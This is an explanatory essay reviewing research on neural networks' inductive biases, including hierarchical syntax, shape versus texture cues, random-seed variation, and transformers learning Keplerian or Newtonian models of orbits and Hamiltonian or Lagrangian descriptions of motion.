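GRUs and LSTMs with location-based attention usually followed opposite rules, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. Part of the reason seems to be that a GRU keeps the values in its memory between −1 and 1, while an LSTM can let some of them grow without limit. Unlimited values make it easier to count words, which helps a network track which auxiliary came first. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's values, its score rose from 5% to 43%. When they removed the GRU's limit, its score fell from 78% to 54%.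 The limit affected which rule the networks followed, even though it is not a preference for simplicity.

A second task showed that even the networks that chose the hierarchical rule had no general preference for hierarchy. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where the verb can agree with its subject ("swims") or with the nearest noun ("swim"). Every recurrent network that learned the task nearly always made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Only one network chose the hierarchical rule in both tasks. Its connections followed the correct parse tree of each sentence, a diagram of how the phrases fit inside one another. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on tenses, but only 5% and 7% when the researchers gave it incorrect trees.

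When McCoy and colleagues added questions that fit only one of the rules, both a tree-based network and an ordinary GRU learned that rule, with 100% accuracy on the first word. Both architectures could therefore learn either rule, and they behaved differently only when the data fit both.

### Longer training and a different objective

Early studies of transformers found that they followed the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) that those studies had stopped training too soon. Researchers usually stop when accuracy on ordinary examples no longer improves. At that point, the average score on the tie-breaking questions was below 40%, but after 300,000 training steps it had risen to nearly 90%. Networks with an intermediate number of layers learned the hierarchical rule in most runs, while the shallowest and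 deepest networks rarely or never did.

This is odd if the network is a Bayesian learner choosing between two tied rules. Both rules already gave the right answer to every training question, and more passes through the same data added no evidence, so the odds between them should not have changed. Either the network was not weighing the rules as a Bayesian would, or the rules were not tied on everything it had to predict.

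Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found evidence for the second explanation. They trained transformers with five objectives, which determine what counts as an error. Language modelling penalises mistakes in predicting every word of both the statement and the question, a total of 21 words and symbols in a typical example. A closely related objective covers only the ten in the question. Language modelling was the only objective that consistently led to the hierarchical rule across all the tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions, while the best result for any other objective was 60%, which required a deeper network.

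The training objective also affected which rule recurrent networks learned. A GRU trained as a language model learned the hierarchical rule, but one trained only to produce the question did not. McCoy and his co-authors had concluded that a human-like preference for hierarchy may require syntactic structure in the architecture, but this result suggests that a suitable objective can sometimes be enough.

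### Whether the simpler rule won

The linear rule looks simpler on its own because it depends only on the order of the words, while the hierarchical rule also depends on clauses. But a learner that has to predict whole sentences needs a grammar that covers them, and the hierarchical grammar may be shorter overall. For example, it can describe a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object, while a grammar that builds sentences strictly from left to right may have to describe it twice.

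Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea on a simpler task in which verbs must agree with nouns. They wrote a hierarchical grammar and a linear one, which each produce 180 sentence patterns, and used the 120 patterns the two share as training data. Their prior gave more probability to grammars with fewer symbols and rules, a method that Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier had applied to the speech children hear. They also included a grammar that lists the 120 patterns and one that allows any type of word to follow any other. The table gives logarithms of probabilities, so numbers closer to zero mean higher probability.

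| Grammar | Simplicity (prior) | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |
| List of patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 |
| Any word after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 |

The linear grammar fit slightly better, but the hierarchical grammar scored much better overall because it was much simpler. Transformers trained on these patterns also followed the hierarchical rule almost always. With only 12 patterns, the grammar that allows any order scored best overall, and the transformers favoured neither the linear nor the hierarchical rule. Changing the strength of the prior did not change these rankings.

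But much of the simplicity gap came from how the researchers had written the linear grammar. When they used an automatic search to merge redundant symbols in both grammars, the gap in the prior shrank from 252 to 48. The hierarchical grammar still had the better total score, but by 67 instead of 229. A better search might reduce the gap further.

The comparison also can't explain the effect of depth, because the grammars' scores don't depend on how many layers the network has. On the 12 patterns, two-layer transformers almost always followed the linear rule, while those with more than four layers had no preference.

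So the winning rule was simpler by one reasonable measure, the length of a grammar for all the training sentences, but more complicated by another, the length of the rule itself. If every transformer had followed the linear rule, someone could have explained that by simplicity too. Ahuja and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fixing one measure and comparing its predictions with what the networks learned. However, they tested only two sets of patterns and describe the result as a correlation.

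### Sentences that contain no questions

In half of the training examples in these experiments, the network only has to copy a statement. These examples contain no questions, so they cannot contradict either rule for forming questions. Yet in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that these examples largely determine which rule a transformer learns.

The important feature is centre embedding, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "the newts *who don't fly* do see my yak". None of 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the copied sentences had no centre embedding, but the runs strongly favoured that rule when every copied sentence had it. Every run in both groups scored 100% on ordinary examples. The interruption separates a verb from its subject, so word order becomes a poor guide to which words belong together. A network that learns to handle this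 when copying apparently uses the same structure for questions.

With a mixture of copied sentences, the result depended on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Some runs settled on one rule and finished with a score of either 0% or 100%. Others switched between the rules throughout training, even though their accuracy on ordinary examples stayed perfect. The number of different sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than five, the networks memorised the structures instead of learning a general rule. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with at least 50 they reliably learned the hierarchical rule, provided that all the copied sentences had centre embedding.

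A single network can contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues stopped one transformer after 15,000 steps, when it scored 30% on the tie-breaking questions, and searched for parts of its attention mechanism to switch off. Removing one set of parts raised the score to 100%, and removing another lowered it to 0%. The researchers could still find both smaller networks late in training. When they added 10,000 examples that contradicted the linear rule, they could no longer find a smaller network that followed it. These transformers seem to keep a second hypothesis for as long as the data allow it, which is more like a Bayesian learner averaging over hypotheses than a learner choosing the simplest one.

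### Shape against texture

A photograph of a cat usually contains both the outline of a cat and the texture of fur, and either can be enough to predict the label. To separate the two cues, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images in 2019 that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The usual score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

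where $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images that the viewer labels by shape, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number labelled by texture. The score ignores all other answers. A network that answers "boat" 30 times, "chair" 70 times and something else 900 times has the same shape bias, 30%, as one that answers "boat" 300 times and "chair" 700 times.

According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people choose shape over texture about 95% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chooses texture on 70–80% of trials. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people and this network break the same tie in opposite ways.

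Several recent studies question whether the test separates the cues. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" in these images also contains colours, contours and parts of silhouettes. People also answered by choosing among icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows more examples in which the outline of the second object is visible in what should be pure texture. *Visual Anagrams* describes a check that removes the texture from the background and leaves it only on the object. This should not change the score much if the score measures how a network represents shape, but it raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training against texture did on the original images.

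Researchers also use this score to compare convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can relate distant patches from the first layer. This might make it easier for transformers to use outlines. But if changing the background can move a network's score that far, a difference in score between the two architectures is weak evidence that they favour different cues.

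Training also affects the choice. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares networks trained with and without a sequence of images modelled on how human vision develops, and reports that the sequence makes them rely more on shape. Part of the difference between people and standard networks may therefore come from what each has seen, and in what order, rather than how each is built.

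Simplicity doesn't obviously favour either shape or texture. An outline takes few strokes to draw, but a network has to combine information from all over the image to recognise it. A patch of fur contains far more detail, yet a small part of it is enough to identify the texture. Which cue is simpler depends on whether one counts the length of the description or the work needed to use it, as with short programs and fast programs.

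### The same network with a different random seed

If two networks have the same architecture, data and objective, any difference between them must come from chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They did this 100 separate times, each starting from the same copy of BERT. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

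All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples, and any two typically agreed on 93% of them. The researchers then used examples designed to detect a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. On similar examples with a prepositional phrase, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

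The differences in ordinary accuracy may be smaller than they look. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) repeated this kind of training 1,000 times on another language task. For the smaller version of BERT, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points over all the examples that could have been in it. The rest came from which examples the test set happened to contain. The larger version was unstable even over all possible examples, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points.

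The 100 networks did take some of the same shortcuts. Nearly all of them, for instance, wrongly treated "the senators were helped by the managers" as implying that the senators helped the managers, and none scored above 4% on sentences of this type. Chance therefore had little influence on some results, and in those cases the networks often gave the same wrong answer.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found similar effects in image recognition, medical imaging and other practical applications. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from different seeds, and 30 copies of a larger image network from a shared starting point. The table compares how much the copies varied on ordinary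 and altered photographs.

| Network | Photographs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Larger network | Altered contrast | 46.2% | 1.9 |

Copies with similar accuracy can give different answers. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the copies were right only 26% of the time on ObjectNet, and when both are wrong they can give different wrong answers.

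D'Amour and colleagues also give an example simple enough to work through, a standard model of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early in the epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Early data determine this rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The rate is 0.1 per day if $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$, and also if $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. Both settings use the same equations and the same number of parameters, so it is hard to see how a preference for simplicity could favour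 either one.

Differences between seeds count against the third premise of the argument from simplicity, that the preference for simple hypotheses is strong enough to single out one. Two copies of one network have the same architecture, so any bias it has towards simple functions was too weak here to make them agree. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training such a network can settle equally well on many different settings of the weights, and that a stronger inductive bias would make the results more consistent. They contrast this with children, who tend to reach similar grammars despite hearing very different sentences.

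### Quantum neural networks

*Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (Pointing, 2024) tested whether quantum neural networks favour simple functions as ordinary ones do. In a quantum neural network, an encoder first writes the input into the state of a few qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A circuit with adjustable settings then changes that state, and measuring one qubit gives the answer.

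The method resembles that of the earlier experiments with random weights. With five yes-or-no inputs, a function is a list of 32 answers. Pointing drew 100,000 random settings of the circuit for each of four encodings and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how well their lists compressed. It also counted how often the rarer answer appeared in each list, to identify lopsided functions that nearly always give the same answer. Lopsided lists compress well, so a network that merely favours one answer can look as if it favours simplicity. A list can also be simple without being lopsided, as 010101… is.

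| Encoding | What it does with the inputs | Functions favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Sets one qubit for each input | None |
| ZZ feature map | Uses the inputs as angles in the circuit | Lopsided functions, and parity |
| Random ReLU | Passes the inputs through a random layer first | Lopsided functions |
| Amplitude | Writes the inputs into the sizes of the state's components | Simple functions |

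Only amplitude encoding produced a bias like that of an ordinary network, but it rules out at least 2 of the 256 functions of three inputs and at least 5,612 of the 65,536 functions of four, whatever the circuit's settings. Pointing proves that basis encoding has no bias if the circuit can produce every function. When Pointing chose settings that fitted 16 of the 32 answers, networks with this encoding were wrong about half the time on the other 16, which is what random guessing would give.

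A bias towards simplicity therefore does not automatically carry over to a different kind of computer. In these experiments it depended on how the data entered the machine. Müller similarly notes that the choice of format can change the complexity of a box of gas. The circuits were very small, so other designs might behave differently. Pointing suggests that there is a trade-off between having a useful bias and being able to produce every function, but ordinary networks seem to do both.

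Parity, the function that the ZZ feature map favours, outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Its list of outputs compresses poorly, so Pointing classes it as complex. But a program for parity needs only a short loop that flips its output whenever it reads a 1, so by program length it is one of the simplest functions.

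## Models of motion that predict alike and represent different physics

The two rules for forming English questions give different results for some sentences, so researchers can tell from a network's answers which rule it follows. But rival theories in physics may give the same answer for everything a network has to predict. Researchers then have to look inside the network, or give it a new task that would be done differently under each theory. Three linked studies did this with networks that predict the motion of planets, springs and pendulums.

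Johannes Kepler described a planet's orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. One can predict the planet's motion by finding the shape and direction of the ellipse that fits its past positions and continuing along it. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force. With his laws, one calculates the force from the planet's current position, uses it to update the velocity, moves the planet a small step and repeats. For a single planet and perfect measurements, the two methods predict the same positions for ever, so they are tied even though only Newton's represents a force. A second heavy star would break the tie, because the orbit would no longer be an ellipse.

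### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Each solar system had one star and up to ten planets, which did not attract one another. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

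The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect. Such a high $R^2$ is easier to reach than it looks, because planets move little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position removes more than 99.8% of the squared error of guessing the average position of its orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

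Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to test whether the transformer represented orbits in Newton's terms. The researchers first specify a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them. They then create many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. They fine-tune the network on each task, which means training it a little further, and look at its answers to new inputs.

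The simplest example is a counter that moves along a row of five squares, which Vafa and colleagues call a lattice. It starts on the first square, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it where it is. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second square. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, show the network 100 labelled sequences and ask it to label others. They do this 100 times with new labels. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$ after training on dataset $D$, the probe estimates

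$$P\bigl(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{same state}\bigr)$$

and

$$1 - P\bigl(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{different states}\bigr).$$

The first quantity measures how consistently the network labels inputs that share a state, and the second measures how well it distinguishes inputs in different states. A network that labels everything 0 is perfectly consistent but does not distinguish the states at all. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

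The probe uses predictions to detect differences in ontology. Two networks that perform equally well on the original task may still extend new labels differently, because one groups sequences by square and the other groups them in some other way. But the researchers have to choose which grouping to test before they start. As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, a low score is evidence that the network doesn't use that grouping, but it doesn't reveal which one the network does use.

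For the planets, the state consisted of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Each of the 100 tasks was to compute a different weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the true state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. This is evidence against a Newtonian representation, but a network that represented orbits as ellipses might also do badly on this test, even if its representation was coherent.

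### Five force laws from one network

Vafa and colleagues then asked the transformer for the force itself. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

They fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. They took five random samples of its predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers.

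| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if a different law applied to each sample.

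None of the formulas is Newton's, but they probably shouldn't be called five laws. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single fixed function. Three of the formulas leave out distance. The second is nearly constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so $\cos(2.19\,m_1)$ is almost exactly 1. The search seems to have failed five times to describe predictions that follow no short formula.

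The orbits also lacked some of the information that the task required. Newton's second law says that force equals mass times acceleration, so

$$m_1 a = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad a = G\,\frac{m_2}{r^2}.$$

A heavy planet and a light one follow the same path if the star hardly moves, because the planet's mass cancels. Hypotheses that differ only in that mass are therefore practically tied in predicting the planet's positions. The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the transformer two true forces from each test orbit, which is enough in principle to work out the constant $Gm_1m_2$.

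They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal how the masses compare. This time the search gave a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$. This force correctly weakens with distance, but the formula is still wrong, so the hidden mass does not fully explain the failure.

A smaller test used three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, and had to fill in the rest. The models were not told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, although such models are trained on a great deal of text about physics. Evidently, a model with access to a law will not necessarily use it on an unlabelled task.

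### Whether fine-tuning erased the force

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it might destroy the representation it is supposed to reveal. To check this, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* using a linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged. A linear probe is a linear model fitted to a network's internal activity to test whether a quantity can be predicted from that activity. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true forces on 50 test sets outside the range of the training data.

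| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The low score for raw positions suggests that the network had partly calculated the force. After full fine-tuning, speed and distance became harder to read from the parts of the network that had changed most, while mass stayed as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every planet orbited a star of one solar mass.

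This is a good reason not to take poor results after fine-tuning as proof that the original network contained nothing about forces. It applies best to the test on our own solar system. According to Vafa and colleagues, the stars in the systems behind the five formulas ranged from half to five solar masses, and so that data was not narrow in the same way.

The two methods also test different things. The linear probe shows that information about the force was present, while the inductive bias probe shows that the network did not rely on it when learning something new. These findings can both be true, in which case the transformer has information about the force but does not use it as Newton did. Whether its ontology includes forces then depends on whether having this information is enough or the network must also use it.

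### Five architectures on two simpler tasks

Vafa and colleagues tested only transformers on the orbits, but they compared five architectures on the row of squares and the board game Othello: a transformer, a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2. The two Mamba networks are newer designs that, like the RNN and LSTM, carry a memory from one token to the next. They trained each network to predict the next move. In Othello, the state is the whole board, and many different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

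All five networks chose legal moves every time on the row of squares and more than 99% of the time in Othello. They differed much more on the inductive bias probe.

| Architecture | Squares: respects | Squares: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
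| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The LSTM had the best scores on the squares and the worst in Othello. The transformer had the worst scores on the squares but was best at respecting the state in Othello. So none of these architectures has a general tendency to recover the true state, and success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. The scores also depend on how much new data the network receives. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer's first Othello score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 and its second rose from 0.62 to 0.85.

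All five networks, however, were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. The same happened on the row of squares, where the three middle squares all allow a move in either direction. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right.

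This is some evidence that different learners can settle on the same categories, but the likely cause is their shared task. All five had learned to predict the next move, and for that purpose two boards with the same legal moves are nearly interchangeable, although later moves may reveal the difference. Networks trained to predict the winner might well group the boards differently.

### Two positions or a hundred

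Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit transformer had not learned Newton's force. They first suspected the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 initially random numbers, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

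More data improves the map, but more bins make it worse. In small networks trained on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}},$$

where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this, but found that bins worked better. The difficulty is that a network forecasting a whole orbit uses its own predictions as inputs, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network much better at correcting such errors. With the best amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate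 forecasts than bins at every dataset size they tried.

These changes improved the predictions but still did not lead to an accurate representation of the force. The last change was to the context, the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's method needs only two. If $\vec r_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps and $\vec a_t$ the acceleration, then for short steps

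$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_t.$$

The first two terms on the right continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the Sun. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different contexts on simulated orbits of one planet around a fixed star. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, which are the lengths of its two axes and a vector along the longer one. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ for the best layer of each network.

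| Context | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew, probes recovered the force less accurately and the ellipse more accurately. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian. The probe misses 0.1% of the variation in the force in the Newtonian network and about 10% in the Keplerian one. That is a large difference, but an $R^2$ of 0.9 is still far from zero, so each network also contains a rougher version of the other's quantities. The networks seem to differ more in how precisely they represent each quantity than in which quantities they represent.

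The network with the longer context made more accurate forecasts, so the two were not exactly tied either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a calculation from two positions much more than an ellipse fitted to many. In their simulations, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves about 0.2 units per step. If each coordinate has random noise of 0.1, the difference between two successive positions is uncertain by about 0.14 in each coordinate, which is most of the distance travelled. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions averages out much of the noise.

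For the network with the long context, fitting ellipses had an advantage unrelated to simplicity. That network could use more evidence, and fitting the whole orbit made better use of it. The network with the short context did not have that option. How much of the past each network had in its context therefore decided which method it learned. If program length had decided this, one might have expected both networks to learn Newton's method, which is arguably the shorter program. Newton's step takes one line, while moving along an ellipse at the right speed requires solving an awkward equation at every step.

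In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu concludes from the work that world models are not unique. People can predict where a ball will land by extending its curve, probably without calculating any forces. Liu expects that more varied tasks would favour Newton's laws, because fitting ellipses fails for chaotic motion. He also allows that people in a parallel universe with the same physical laws might have developed a fundamentally different theory. Liu writes that the transformer in the original experiment was learning Kepler's laws, but the evidence for ellipses comes from the new networks. The original transformer had such a poor map of space that it may have represented neither theory well.

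### What a linear probe can miss

The approximate formula for Newton's step can be rearranged to give the acceleration:

$$\vec a_t \approx \frac{\vec r_{t+1} - 2\vec r_t + \vec r_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of three positions, which a linear probe can calculate. If a network stores the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, the probe may be able to read the acceleration even though the network never calculated a force. The approximation fails for orbits that bend sharply between steps, and the simulations included some of these, so it probably cannot account for an $R^2$ of 0.999 on its own. But a probe should have some success in reading the force from any network that predicts well. Internò and colleagues make a related point in favour of their method, giving a limit on the probe's error that shrinks as the network's predictions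 improve.

A network's predictions may also depend little on a quantity that a probe can read from it. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) demonstrated this with a planning program that had to swing a pole upright on a simulated cart. The program had a perfect record of the current state, but its rule for calculating the next state contained added errors. Its performance fell, although linear probes could still read the state perfectly. A good probe score therefore does not show that a model has the right laws of motion.

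Liu and colleagues accept that probes require researchers to know in advance what to look for. A more convincing test would change the supposed force inside the network and check whether the predicted orbit bends as Newton's laws require. Neither they nor Internò and colleagues report such a test.

### A network with 172 terms to choose from

Kepler's and Newton's methods can give different predictions outside simple orbits. The Hamiltonian and Lagrangian descriptions of motion, named after William Rowan Hamilton and Joseph-Louis Lagrange, match much more closely. Both start from the energy of motion, $T$, and the stored energy, $V$. The Hamiltonian is usually their sum, $T + V$, and the Lagrangian their difference, $T - V$.

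For a weight on a spring with position $x$ and velocity $y$, suitable units give $T = \tfrac12 y^2$ and $V = \tfrac12 x^2$. Let $S$ stand for whichever function one uses, and let $S_x$ be the rate at which it changes with $x$. Hamilton's rule for the acceleration is

$$\dot y = -S_x,$$

and Lagrange's is

$$\dot y = S_{yy}^{-1}\,(S_x - S_{xy}\,y),$$

where the double subscripts mean taking the rate of change twice. With $S = T + V$, the first rule gives $-x$. With $S = T - V$, the second rule gives $-x$ as well. The two descriptions are exactly tied on the spring, whether or not one regards them as separate theories.

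Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could learn either description, or a mixture of many others. For each physical system, a small network turns the position and velocity into a single number, $S$. A final layer, which all the systems share, calculates rates of change of $S$ and combines them to predict the acceleration. It can use four vectors ($x$, $y$, $S_x$ and $S_y$) and six matrices ($S_{xx}$, $S_{yy}$, $S_{xy}$ and their inverses). Each term is a vector on its own or a vector multiplied by one or two of the matrices, so the number of terms is

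$$4 + 6 \times 4 + 6 \times 6 \times 4 = 172.$$

Training adjusts the function $S$ and the weight of each term. It also penalises large weights and large activity, which favours networks that use few terms.

Despite these penalties, a network trained on the spring kept 42 significant terms, when the single term $x$ with a weight of −1 would have been enough. It kept so many because $S_{xx}$, $S_{xy}$ and $S_{yy}$ are constants when $S$ is at most quadratic, which makes dozens of terms multiples of $x$. The penalties favoured simpler theories but were too weak to select the simplest one.

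When Fu and colleagues added a pendulum, a body moving under gravity and a spring at speeds close to that of light, the number of significant terms fell because fewer terms could explain all the systems at once. But the networks tended to keep terms that had worked on the original spring. When the researchers started with the harder systems, the networks relied more on terms containing $S_x$ and $y$. The theory a network learned therefore depended partly on the order in which the researchers introduced the systems.

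### Whether the fifty networks agreed

To compare learners, Fu and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of the four systems, changing only the random seed. The weights and the shape of $S$ varied a great deal between networks. They then recorded the activity of all 172 terms for a batch of 512 examples and reduced it to its first principal component, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation. These components were strongly correlated for most pairs of networks, and Fu and colleagues concluded that two "AI scientists" agree.

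The spring shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one network has learned $S = T + V$ and uses only the term $S_x$, with a weight of −1. Another has learned $S = T - V$ and uses only $S_{yy}^{-1}S_x$, with a weight of 1. The activity of each is $-x$ for every example, so their correlation is perfect, and the test would show complete agreement between a Hamiltonian network and a Lagrangian one.

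The activities of the 172 terms add up to the predicted acceleration. When most of them are multiples of the same quantity, their main pattern will be the acceleration itself, so any two accurate networks will share it. Fu and colleagues say in an appendix that on these four systems the first component does correspond mainly to the true acceleration. The correlation could still have been weak if networks had used large terms that cancel out, because those terms would have dominated their main patterns. The strong correlation shows that few networks did this, perhaps because of the penalty on large activity, but it gives little reason to think that they represented the systems in the same way.

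*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a theoretical result for other kinds of network that share a form of output layer. If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities, and one satisfies a condition on the diversity of its outputs, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, even if their architectures are quite different. But the predictions of separately trained models almost never match exactly, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar representations.

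### From Hamilton to Lagrange

Fu and colleagues also trained networks with 1,000 different seeds on a growing set of systems, adding two invented ones to the original four. Some networks failed on an early system and recovered after meeting a harder one. To classify what a network had learned, the researchers approximated its function by

$$S \approx c_1 T + c_2 V.$$

A network counted as Hamiltonian if $c_1$ and $c_2$ had the same sign and as Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. With only the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. With the harder systems, most became Lagrangian.

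The signs are a weak guide to which rule a network uses, so the networks' apparent agreement on one theory, and their apparent shift together to another as the evidence grew, may not be real. On the spring, the pendulum and the gravitational system, $T$ depends only on velocity, so it contributes nothing to $S_x$. Hamilton's rule then gives the same acceleration for $V + T$, $V - T$ and $V + 100T$. A change of sign in the final layer's weights can also let a version of Lagrange's rule work with $T + V$. Fu and colleagues note that many of the learned functions lay close to the border between the two classes.

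In a second, more informative test, Fu and colleagues checked how well a combination of the 172 activities could reproduce the terms in each rule. The table gives the average $R^2$ for the networks that predicted accurately.

| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Spring near the speed of light | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
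| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

The Lagrangian rule is clearly ahead on three of the four. Fu and colleagues suggest it may be the only accurate description their network can express.

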